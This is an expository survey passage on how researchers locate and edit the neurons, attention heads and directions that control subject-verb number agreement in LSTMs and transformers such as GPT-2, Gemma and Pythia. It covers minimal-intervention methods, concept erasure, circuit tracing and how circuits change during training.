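Most of these values are close to −1 or 1, the limits of a unit's range. Most of the changed units return to roughly their normal activations soon after the subject, but the verb still changes number several words later. De Cao and colleagues suspect that these units trigger a memory of the subject's number, which other units or the LSTM's cell state then hold.

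The search for units to change at every word selected units 79, 498 and 776 in all 25 runs, and three others in 32% to 56% of runs each. Unit 776 and one of those three others, unit 988, are the two number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in 2019 by ablating units one at a time.

The KL penalty made little difference to the accuracy or the number of units. But in the every-word version it cut the divergence from 0.208 to 0.075, while accuracy only fell from 99.8% to 99.3%. So interventions of the same size can flip the verb about equally well but differ almost threefold in how much they disturb the model's other predictions. De Cao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the penalty hardly matters, and they take this as a sign that the units specialise in grammatical number.

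The Hard Concrete search is also faster than REINFORCE, an older method that samples masks at random and makes the successful ones more likely. With the same budget, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to find 6 units that flipped 87.6% of verbs, while Hard Concrete took half an hour to find an average of 4.3 units that flipped 92.3%. With a looser budget, REINFORCE used 20 units and flipped every verb, so the number of units found depends partly on the budget the experimenter sets. Hard Concrete gave similar results on five LSTMs trained from different random starting points, with an average of 4.7 units flipping 88.7% of verbs. However, the sentences all had a fixed structure and used only 20 nouns, so it isn't clear that the same units would work on more varied text.

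### Small sets of neurons in transformers

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, look for small sets across all the layers of three transformers with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the attention heads' outputs at the last token, not MLP neurons. They also have a different goal, which is to make a model perform a task that it would normally need examples to recognise. Given only the word "Ecuador", for instance, the model should answer "Quito". The method, DSI, has four steps:

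1. Record each neuron's average activation on prompts that contain ten examples of the task, and on prompts that contain none. The difference is the neuron's shift.
2. Multiply each shift by a gradient, calculated with frozen nonlinearities as in relevance patching, to estimate its effect. Start with the n neurons that have the largest estimates.
3. Adjust how much of its shift each neuron receives, to make the right answers more likely. Neurons can enter or leave the set, but it can never contain more than n.
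4. Repeat the search from ten starting points, to reduce the risk of getting stuck on a poor solution.

The third step is needed because neurons interact. In a toy example from Ernst and colleagues, a network computes x² by making two copies of x and multiplying them. When x is 0, adding 1 to one of the copies has no effect, because the other copy is still 0. Adding 1 to x before the network copies it raises the output from 0 to 1, and making both changes raises it to 2. A method that tests changes separately would discard the first change, although it doubles the effect of the second. Recalculating the gradient after each adjustment reveals such interactions.

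Ernst and colleagues tested DSI on 12 tasks. Six are "abstractive", such as translating a word into French, and six are "extractive", such as picking the fruit out of a list of three words. They compared it with function vectors, a standard steering method that averages the outputs of influential attention heads and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. The table gives average accuracy without any examples in the prompt:

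| Intervention | Llama 3.2, abstractive | Qwen 3, abstractive | Llama 3.2, extractive | Qwen 3, extractive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 4% | 28% | 3% |
| Function vector, best layer | 57% | 33% | 63% | 43% |
| 64 neurons, first estimate only | 66% | 53% | 73% | 65% |
| 64 neurons, full DSI | 89% | 87% | 98% | 98% |

Function vectors don't fit the architecture of the third model, Gemma 3, on which DSI with 64 neurons scored 86% and 96%. The three models have between 69,632 and 147,456 eligible neurons, so 64 is less than 0.1% of the total in each. Often 4 to 32 neurons were enough.

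The comparison with function vectors is somewhat uneven, because DSI optimises its intervention for each task and a function vector is just an average. On AxBench, a benchmark of open-ended writing, DSI did about as well as recent dense methods, some of which also use optimisation, when it could change as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. Accuracy on the 12 tasks also doesn't measure side effects on other prompts. The AxBench results give some reason to doubt that the neurons are specific to one behaviour. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Ernst and colleagues compared sets of 256 neurons that steered the model towards 150 different concepts, and 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of the sets.

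### Nudging activations along a probe's gradient

The other approach is to let many neurons change but move them as little as possible. An early version is the 2018 LSTM experiment that Millière describes, by Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*. They trained probes to read the verb's number from the LSTM's hidden states and memory cells. They then ran the LSTM up to the subject of a new sentence, stopped it, and measured the probe's error. The gradient of that error gives the direction in which the activations have to move for the probe's reading to improve fastest. For a logistic probe with the usual loss, a step in this direction is

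h′ = h + 0.5 × (y − p) × w

where w is the probe's weight vector, p is the probability it gives to "plural", and y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The step is large when the probe is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is right. After the step, the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. Before the nudge, the LSTM preferred "suggest" to "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003" by 0.06 in log probability. With the nudge, it preferred "suggests" by 0.75, and the log probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb changed by less than 0.03. There were no strong side effects across the whole corpus either.

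The experimenters supplied the correct grammatical number for every sentence, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the LSTM could have corrected itself. The step also isn't necessarily the smallest that would work. Giulianelli and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 by trial, and they used the direction that changes the probe's reading fastest, which may not be the direction that changes the verb fastest.

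### Removing a property with the least average change

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an exact solution to a related problem: how to remove a property from a set of activations, so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the activations as little as possible on average.

They first proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation vector. The proof that equal averages are enough is short. If a linear classifier is trained to tell singular sentences from plural ones, its average output on each class depends only on that class's average activation vector. When the two vectors are equal, the average output is the same for both classes, and with the usual convex loss functions, varying the output around that average can't reduce the loss.

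To remove grammatical number, then, it is enough to make the singular and plural averages equal. Let d be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together. For two classes, and if Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula reduces to

x′ = x − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

Every activation vector moves along the line between the two averages. The fraction, which accounts for the correlations between neurons, determines how far it moves.

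An invented example with two neurons shows why the correlations matter. Neuron A averages 1 on plural sentences and −1 on singular ones. Neuron B averages 0 on both, so it carries no linear information about number. A has a variance of 2, B has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Setting A to zero would remove number, at an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead sets A to half of B's value, which is the best linear guess of A from B. This also removes number, but the average squared change is only 1.75, because A keeps the part of its variation that it shares with B. Earlier methods assumed that the best edit was an orthogonal projection, which corresponds to setting A to zero. (Rank-one weight edits rely on similar least-squares reasoning, applied to weights.)

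A smaller edit can change the conclusion of an experiment. The amnesic probing study by Elazar and colleagues used INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the direction it uses. When Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, it removed 360 dimensions and had its largest effect at layer 6. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, and its largest effect was at layer 11. INLP's peak at layer 6 may well have come from the other information it destroyed.

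Belrose and colleagues also removed part of speech from every layer of several larger models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that ignores the correlations. Deleting random directions left it at 0.69. Predicting from token frequencies alone would give a loss of 2.90, so the older method did more damage than ignoring the context entirely. But in Pythia 6.9B, LEACE itself raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, above the frequency-only loss of 2.66, so it probably removed more than part of speech.

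The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the formula, and a nonlinear classifier may still recover the property, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They also proved that if two yes-or-no properties are correlated in the data, erasing one must either destroy all linear information about the other or leave the erased property linearly readable among examples that share the same value of the other. They saw this in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE had erased the chest tube from a model's image representations, a classifier could still detect it among patients with the same diagnosis. The proof also applies to grammar. If plural subjects mostly come with singular attractors in a set of sentences, erasing the subject's number would either remove all linear information about the attractor's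 number or leave the subject's number linearly readable among sentences whose attractors have the same number.

### Flipping the verb along a single axis

Erasing grammatical number should at best leave a model undecided between "is" and "are". *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) flips the verb by reflecting the residual stream along one direction. Schiffman looked for directions along which the activations vary a lot between prompts and to which the verb preference is sensitive. In six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, one direction stood out far above the rest. It is almost the same as the difference between the average plural and singular activations, which is the d that LEACE uses.

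With q as this direction, scaled to length 1, and μ as the average activation vector, the intervention is

h′ = h − 2s [(h − μ) · q] q

The number in square brackets is the activation's position along the axis, measured from the average. The intervention multiplies that position by 1 − 2s, where s is the strength. A strength of 0.5 moves the position to the average, and a strength of 1 moves it to the same distance on the other side.

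Schiffman tested the axis on 600 prompts, each with an attractor that differs in number from the subject. The score is the chance that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a randomly chosen plural subject than after a randomly chosen singular one. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a model that always favours plural verbs more strongly after singular subjects scores 0.

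| Model | Unchanged | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | Axis reflected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

Removing the axis takes the scores well below 0.5, although a model with no information about number should be guessing. The attractors probably explain this. If the remaining directions encode the attractor's number, a model that relies on them will favour the wrong verb. That would also explain why keeping only the axis improves on the unchanged model.

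The axis is a minimal intervention in that it is a single direction, but moving along it can change all of the residual stream's coordinates, which number between 768 and 5,120 in these models. Schiffman intervened at the last token before the verb, using the layer in each model where reflection had the most effect. These layers were all late, from layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA to the last layer in Gemma and GPT-2 Large. By then the model has mostly computed which verb to use, so the experiment provides little evidence about how it identified the subject.

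#### Choosing the strength

A full reflection often goes further than necessary. After "The key next to the cabinets", it cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The gap went from −2.1 to 4.3, so the model ended up preferring the wrong verb about twice as strongly as it had preferred the right one. When a model is writing freely, Schiffman therefore calculates a new strength for each token:

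1. Run the model normally. If "is", "are", "was" and "were" have little probability between them, leave this token alone. Otherwise, record the margin, which is the log of the two plural verbs' combined probability divided by that of the two singular ones.
2. Run it again with a small trial strength. The gain is the change in the margin divided by the trial strength.
3. Choose a target just past zero on the other side. The strength to use is the target minus the original margin, divided by the gain.

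For example, suppose the margin is 2 and a trial strength of 0.1 lowers it to 1.6. With a target of −0.1,

gain = (1.6 − 2) / 0.1 = −4

strength = (−0.1 − 2) / (−4) = 0.525

This multiplies the position along the axis by 1 − 2 × 0.525 = −0.05, so the activation ends up just past the average instead of fully reflected. The calculation assumes that the margin keeps falling at the same rate as in the trial. If it doesn't, the verb may not flip, or the margin may overshoot. The result is also only the shortest movement along this axis, and a smaller movement in a different direction might flip the same verb.

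In all six models, this produced agreement errors in running text. GPT-2 Medium continued "We hold these truths to be self-evident" with "that all men is created equal, that they is endowed by their Creator". LLaMA wrote "artificial intelligence have already made great strides", even though Schiffman had used only forms of "to be" to find the axis. The axis therefore affects number agreement beyond the choice between "is" and "are".

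### Why the answer may not be the smallest or the only one

Neither the mask search nor DSI is certain to find the smallest set of neurons that works, because both improve gradually from a starting point and can stop at a solution that no small adjustment improves, even if a better one exists. Results from both methods also show that different sets of neurons can produce the same behaviour. De Cao and colleagues' search settled on different units in different runs. When Ernst and colleagues confined DSI to one layer, a third of the way through the model, it did much worse with small sets, but sets of 64 or more neurons could still be effective.

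A set of neurons may not be the smallest even if every neuron in it is necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network that combines the outputs of six components using XOR, which cancels out two identical values. One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, and the last always outputs 0. The whole network outputs x₂.

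The set containing x₂ and both copies of x₁ gives the right output because the copies cancel, and removing any one component breaks it. Hadad and colleagues call such a set locally minimal. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves x₂, which works alone. A stricter test requires that removing any group of components breaks the set. The pair x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ passes, since together they give x₂ and neither does so alone, but it is twice the size of the smallest set. Hadad and colleagues call a set cardinally minimal only if no smaller set anywhere in the network works.

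For the five LSTM units, checking local minimality would take five more experiments, each leaving out one unit. Checking cardinal minimality would take far more work, because there are about 119 billion ways to choose four or fewer units out of 1,300, and ruling out each one would mean first finding its best replacement values.

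## Which neurons and attention heads make the verb agree with its subject?

The smallest change that flips a verb may not involve the components that the model normally uses for agreement. To find those, researchers have to trace how the model registers whether the subject is singular or plural, carries that information past any words in between, and then favours one form of the verb. They did this first in an LSTM and later in several transformers.

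### Two number units in an LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues gave the first detailed account in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019). They used an LSTM trained on English Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 hidden units. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Only units 776 and 988 had a large effect on accuracy.

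| Start of the sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boys | 100% | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones, and both matter most when there is an attractor. On natural sentences, where guessing would score 50%, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 made little difference.

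Neither unit is needed when the verb directly follows the subject, because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten that encode the number of the most recent noun. These are enough for "The boys greet", but after "The boys near the car" they encode the number of "car". Ablating all ten harmed agreement in sentences like "The boys greet" significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units.

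The two long-range units can ignore the attractor because of how an LSTM stores information. Each unit has a memory cell, which the network updates at every word:

new value = f × old value + i × candidate value

The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word. At "boys", the plural unit's i rises and its cell stores a value that stands for "plural". Over the next few words, f stays close to 1 and i falls close to 0, so the cell keeps its value and "car" barely affects it. When the model predicts the verb, the unit's output weights raise the scores of plural forms relative to singular ones.

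The gates can do this only if something signals that the subject's verb has not yet appeared. Lakretz and colleagues looked for such a signal by training a regression to predict, from the hidden units, how many phrases are open at each word. Unit 1150, one of the most heavily weighted in the regression, stays active from the subject to its verb, even if a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and its activity drops sharply afterwards. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong, and they push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0. The causal evidence is weaker than for the number units. Ablating the syntax units as a group harmed agreement across an intervening noun, but the evidence for unit 1150's specific role comes from its activity and weights.

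A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), repeated the ablations on 20 LSTMs trained on Italian. Removing fewer than four units was enough to reduce every model to chance on sentences with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Seven of the models had a unit that stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one.

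The follow-up also tested the prediction that, with so few units carrying number over a distance, the network shouldn't be able to track the number of two subjects at once. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the number units store the number of "boy" until "knows", which leaves nothing reliable to link "farmer" with "watches". The LSTM fell below chance on inner verbs like this one, while Italian speakers made more errors on them but stayed above chance. This correct prediction is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because nobody had used such sentences to find it.

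### Effects by layer in GPT-2

Transformers have no memory cells, so they must carry the subject's number to the verb in some other way. Finlayson and colleagues patched individual neurons in GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They defined a neuron as one coordinate of a layer's output, so GPT-2 has between 768 and 1,600 neurons per layer, depending on its size. They selected the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects in each layer and compared the layers.

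In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects kept growing towards the top of the model when the verb came right after the subject, as in "The athlete confuses". When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these models have two agreement mechanisms, much like the LSTM's short-range and long-range units. XLNet showed the second pattern in every construction. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this is because XLNet trains on words in many different orders, which may discourage a separate mechanism for adjacent words.

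The two patterns may simply show whether attention had to move information about number, rather than two different ways of detecting it. Patching the last layer's output at the position where a model predicts the verb would almost certainly have an effect, because that output feeds straight into the logits. An effect of zero therefore suggests that the patched neurons were at the subject's position, where a change in the last layer comes too late for any attention head to pass it on. When the verb immediately follows the subject, the model predicts the verb at the subject's position, so the information doesn't have to move. This could also explain XLNet's results, because XLNet makes each prediction at a placeholder for the missing word instead of at the last word.

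In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest neurons in each layer had smaller effects, and the peak effects were spread over more layers. Finlayson and colleagues also tested attention heads but found no consistent pattern, so they couldn't identify what carries grammatical number from the subject to the verb.

### A number signal in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, identified such a head in Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. They used pairs like "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". In the early layers, patching the residual stream at the subject changes the verb. In later layers, the patch has to be at the last word, which receives the subject's number mainly through attention in layer 13.

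Of the heads patched one at a time, head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) had the largest effect. L17 H4 also supports the correct verb, while L17 H7 works against it. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà plotted the outputs of L13 H7, those for singular and plural subjects fell on opposite sides of a single axis.

The neurons that follow turn this signal into a choice of verb. The largest direct contribution to the logits comes from the MLP in layer 13, and most of that comes from a single neuron, number 2069. Gemma's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

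n = g(x · v_gate) × (x · v_in)

The second factor can be negative, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Neuron 2069 promotes "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it is negative. The dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights v_in is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, as expected if the neuron responds to the head's output.

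Ferrando and Costa-jussà used English sentences to find the direction that the head writes along, then showed that adding or subtracting this direction flips the verb between singular and plural in Spanish sentences. They did not patch neuron 2069, so the evidence for its role is its direct contribution to the logits and the match between its weights and the head's output. They studied only one model, but Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) have since used patching to locate agreement heads in five families of models in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*.

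### The circuit in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues give the most complete account so far. They traced grammatical number from the subject to the verb in pythia-1b, a small model from 2023 with 16 layers (numbered from 0), each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. Their main test sentences have the form "The guard near the doctors". The agreement gap averages 3.48 in favour of the correct verb, so the correct verb is about 32 times as likely as the wrong one.

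The circuit consists of one attention head and 18 neurons:

| Components | Token position | Layers | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 neurons | Subject | 1 to 12 | Respond to plural nouns |
| Head L13 H7 | Last word before the verb | 13 | Brings number to this position |
| 3 neurons | Last word before the verb | 14 | Promote the correct verb |
| 5 neurons | Last word before the verb | 14 and 15 | Promote the wrong verb |

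The most important head has the same label as the one in Gemma 2B only by coincidence, because the two models were trained separately and heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily.

#### From the subject to the verb

Yao and colleagues measured the activations of the ten subject neurons on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words. Neuron 5060 in layer 9 averages 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on other words, and the other nine behave similarly. These neurons therefore detect plurals and hardly distinguish singular nouns from words that aren't nouns.

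The ten neurons probably don't work out the subject's number themselves. Ablating the whole MLP in layer 0 at the subject raised the model's loss on the correct verb by 0.82, so the verb's probability fell by more than half. Ablating the MLP in layer 5 had no such effect. Yao and colleagues suspect that layer 0 constructs the number information and that the ten neurons strengthen it and pass it on.

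Head L13 H7 then brings this information to the last word before the verb. The head's output there is a vector of 256 numbers, but a single direction accounts for all of its effect on agreement. Patching everything except that direction makes almost no difference.

One of the three neurons that promote the correct verb handles plural subjects, and the other two handle singular ones. The plural neuron, number 1160 in layer 14, has an average activation of 2.88 after a plural subject and −0.06 after a singular one. It raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers those of "is", "was" and "has". Neuron 4146 in the same layer does the reverse. Pythia's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so a neuron can't use large positive values for one of singular and plural and large negative values for the other, as Gemma's neuron 2069 does. This may be why Pythia has separate neurons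 for singular and plural.

The last five neurons respond to the subject's number but favour the wrong verb. Ablating all five together increases the gap by about 25%, so ranking neurons only by how much they support the correct verb gives an incomplete picture of the mechanism. It's unclear why the model has these neurons, but they resemble the head in Gemma 2B that opposes agreement.

#### How much of the behaviour it accounts for

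Yao and colleagues compared the circuit with its "scope", all the components they considered for it. The scope contains L13 H7, every MLP neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, and every MLP neuron in layers 14 and 15 at the last word. It has 114,688 neurons, more than 6,000 times as many as the circuit.

| Components changed | Gap after ablation | Necessity | Gap after patching | Sufficiency |
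| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L13 H7 alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| L13 H7 and 18 neurons | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Whole scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

Changing the subject would take the gap to −3.48, and the circuit produces most of that change. Including every other neuron in the scope adds only five percentage points each to necessity and sufficiency. But the head alone accounts for two-thirds of the behaviour. Adding the 18 neurons raises necessity by 11 points and sufficiency by 15, so saying that 18 neurons control agreement without mentioning the head would be misleading.

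A separate test supports the claim that the rest of the scope matters little. Yao and colleagues left the circuit alone and replaced the values of all the other neurons in the scope with their values from randomly chosen sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the subjects of those sentences had the same grammatical number as the original subject, and 3.54 when they had the opposite number. If the other neurons carried much information about number, the gap would have been far smaller in the opposite-number case.

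The circuit also works on sentences that had no part in finding it:

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
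| Wikipedia (80 sentences) | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia sentences come from the WikiText collection, and Yao and colleagues wrote the opposite-number version of each by hand. Sufficiency also stayed above 80% when they replaced the nouns or verbs in the main test sentences, so the circuit is not specific to a few words.

#### What the circuit leaves out

Patching the circuit has much less effect when an adverb comes before the verb. After "The guard near the doctors often", patching it moved the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, whereas changing the subject would have moved it to −3.87. Sufficiency was only 42%, and on average the model still preferred the original verb. Extra adjectives and introductory phrases did not cause this drop. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last word may work only when that word ends a noun phrase. If so, other neurons must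 control agreement after an adverb, but the team has not yet looked for them.

The circuit also omits some known routes for number information. Another head, L15 H2, carries its own, weaker number signal. Some number information also passes through the preposition, where the circuit contains no neurons. L13 H7 gets about half as much of its signal from the preposition as from the subject.

To choose the 18 neurons, Yao and colleagues started with neurons that relevance patching ranked highly, then added a few by hand because their outputs pointed along a number direction. This gave 21 candidates, from which they removed the three that mattered least, one at a time. They describe several of these steps as judgment calls and don't claim that the circuit is the smallest or the best possible. They studied only English and built a full circuit for only one model.

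### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so researchers can trace how the circuit formed. After 512 of the 143,000 training steps, pythia-1b still scored singular verbs higher whatever the subject. By step 2,000 it chose the correct verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, but this fell to 94.8% by the end of training. The average gap grew only slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48.

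The mechanism changed much more than the behaviour. The table shows how many of the top-ranked subject neurons Yao and colleagues needed to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. Each head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
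| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

An experiment at step 2,000 would have identified L15 H7 as the main agreement head, but by the end of training that head hardly mattered. The neurons were more stable, with 18 of the 21 that were enough at step 18,000 still in the final set. Yao and colleagues found which head each neuron worked through by patching the neuron twice, the second time holding one head at its original value. Any effect that disappeared must have gone through that head. Most of the important neurons gradually switched from working through L15 H7 to working through L13 H7.

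The number of neurons needed fell sharply early in training and was lowest at step 18,000. With a stricter threshold of 70%, it rose again at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues think this later rise reflects the model's growing reliance on neurons at the last word, which this measure doesn't count.

They repeated the analysis on ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m, trained from different random starting points. In the eight runs that went smoothly, the number of subject neurons needed fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. The most important head changed in six of the ten runs, and the set of the three most important heads changed between step 2,000 and the end in all ten. The final leading heads were in layers 16 to 23, so knowing the agreement head in one run gives only a rough idea of where to look in another.

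In the other two runs, training was briefly unstable and the loss spiked. One of them needed 12 subject neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, and none of the 12 was among the 30. Its ability to choose the right verb barely declined. The other run went from 35 neurons to 255, with only one neuron in both sets, and it had to relearn agreement. So the same network can use completely different neurons for the same behaviour at different times, which fits the earlier finding that separate searches can find different sets of neurons that work.

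Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had found part of this pattern earlier, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They followed the circuits for four tasks, including agreement, through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They treated each attention head and each MLP layer as a single component, and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Individual components joined and left the circuits during training, but in the task the team examined most closely, choosing the right name, the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models also had larger circuits.

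Nobody has explained why agreement circuits shrink and move. Yao and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the model first assembles a circuit from whatever features are useful, and that this circuit serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one.

### Why neuron counts can't be compared directly

These studies report very different numbers of neurons for what sounds like the same behaviour:

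| Study | Model | What counts as one neuron | Result | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lakretz and colleagues | LSTM | A hidden unit | Ablating either one brings accuracy near chance for one subject number | 2 |
| De Cao and colleagues | LSTM | A hidden unit | New values at the subject flip 89% of verbs | 5 |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | An MLP neuron at one token position | Near-perfect faithfulness and completeness | About 200 |
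| Yao and colleagues | pythia-1b | An MLP neuron at one token position | 78% necessity and 83% sufficiency, together with one head | 18 |

Neuron counts are not directly comparable across these models, partly because the units differ, so a tenfold difference does not mean that agreement is ten times as concentrated in pythia-1b as in Llama. An LSTM unit can hold the subject's number in its memory cell until the verb arrives, whereas a transformer needs an attention head to move it, and a neuron count omits that head. A gated neuron can represent singular and plural with opposite signs, while a neuron in Pythia can represent only one of them strongly. Arora and colleagues also count a neuron twice if it matters at two token positions, so a longer sentence can have a larger circuit without using more neurons.

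The tests also differ. De Cao and colleagues could set their units to extreme values, so they may have needed fewer units than they would have by copying ordinary activations from another sentence. The table leaves out Finlayson and colleagues' result because they decided in advance to examine the top 5% of each layer, so their number doesn't show how many neurons are needed for agreement.

Even within a single model, the number of neurons depends heavily on which components are included and what score they must reach. For the final version of pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues report 10 subject neurons as part of the hand-built circuit, and 31 when subject neurons alone must reach 50% on both scores. With 1,024 neurons from all relevant positions, plus the main heads, both scores are about 98%. A fair comparison between two models requires the same kind of neuron, token positions, replacement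 values and target score, and no two studies in the table match on all four.

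## Are neurons the right units, or are directions and learned features better?

Counting neurons only makes sense if the neuron is a natural unit of the model's computation. A minimal change also needs a unit with one function, because changing a neuron with several functions changes several behaviours. The two main alternatives to neurons are directions that span many neurons and features that a second network learns from the model's activations.

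### Why one neuron can have several jobs

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites an image classifier in which one neuron responds to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

Neurons can be the wrong units because a property doesn't have to line up with a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons. A plural noun adds 1 to both, while an animate noun adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Each neuron responds to both properties, but later layers can still read them separately, since the sum of the neurons gives grammatical number and their difference gives animacy. If an experimenter patches only the first neuron to turn a singular noun into a plural one, the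 sum moves halfway to its plural value, and the difference moves by the same amount, although the noun's animacy hasn't changed.

A network may also need to represent more properties than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three properties if the three directions are 120 degrees apart. When one property is present at strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5, and a nonlinearity that sets negative numbers to zero removes this interference. This arrangement, called superposition, works well as long as the properties rarely occur together, but it means that no neuron can represent only one property.

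### Moving a word into a relative clause

One direction that works as a unit is the axis described earlier that flips a verb's number. Another is the single direction that carries all of the main head's effect on agreement in pythia-1b. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tried a more abstract property in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, namely whether a word is inside a relative clause. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" comes after the relative clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If a model treated the verb as part of the clause, it should make the verb agree with "officers" instead.

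They tested this in BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Their method, AlterRep, has four steps:

1. Use INLP, the repeated probing method described earlier, to find eight perpendicular directions in one layer that show whether a word is inside a relative clause.
2. Run BERT on a sentence with the verb hidden, and measure the position of the hidden verb's activation along each direction.
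3. Make all eight positions positive to encode "inside the clause", or all negative to encode "outside".
4. Multiply these positions by four, leave the rest of the activation alone, and let BERT finish.

With w₁ to w₈ as the directions, each of length 1, and r as the part of the activation h that is perpendicular to all of them, the two altered activations are

h(inside) = r + 4 × (|h · w₁| w₁ + … + |h · w₈| w₈)

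h(outside) = r − 4 × (|h · w₁| w₁ + … + |h · w₈| w₈)

The verbs in the training sentences were all in the past tense, which rarely shows number in English, so the eight directions probably don't encode the verb's own number.

When the clause contained an attractor, BERT originally gave the wrong verb about 8% of the combined probability of "is" and "are". Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised this share by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7 of 12. Encoding the verb as outside the clause lowered the share by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but BERT had little room to improve. On sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, encoding the verb as outside the clause lowered the share by up to 16 points.

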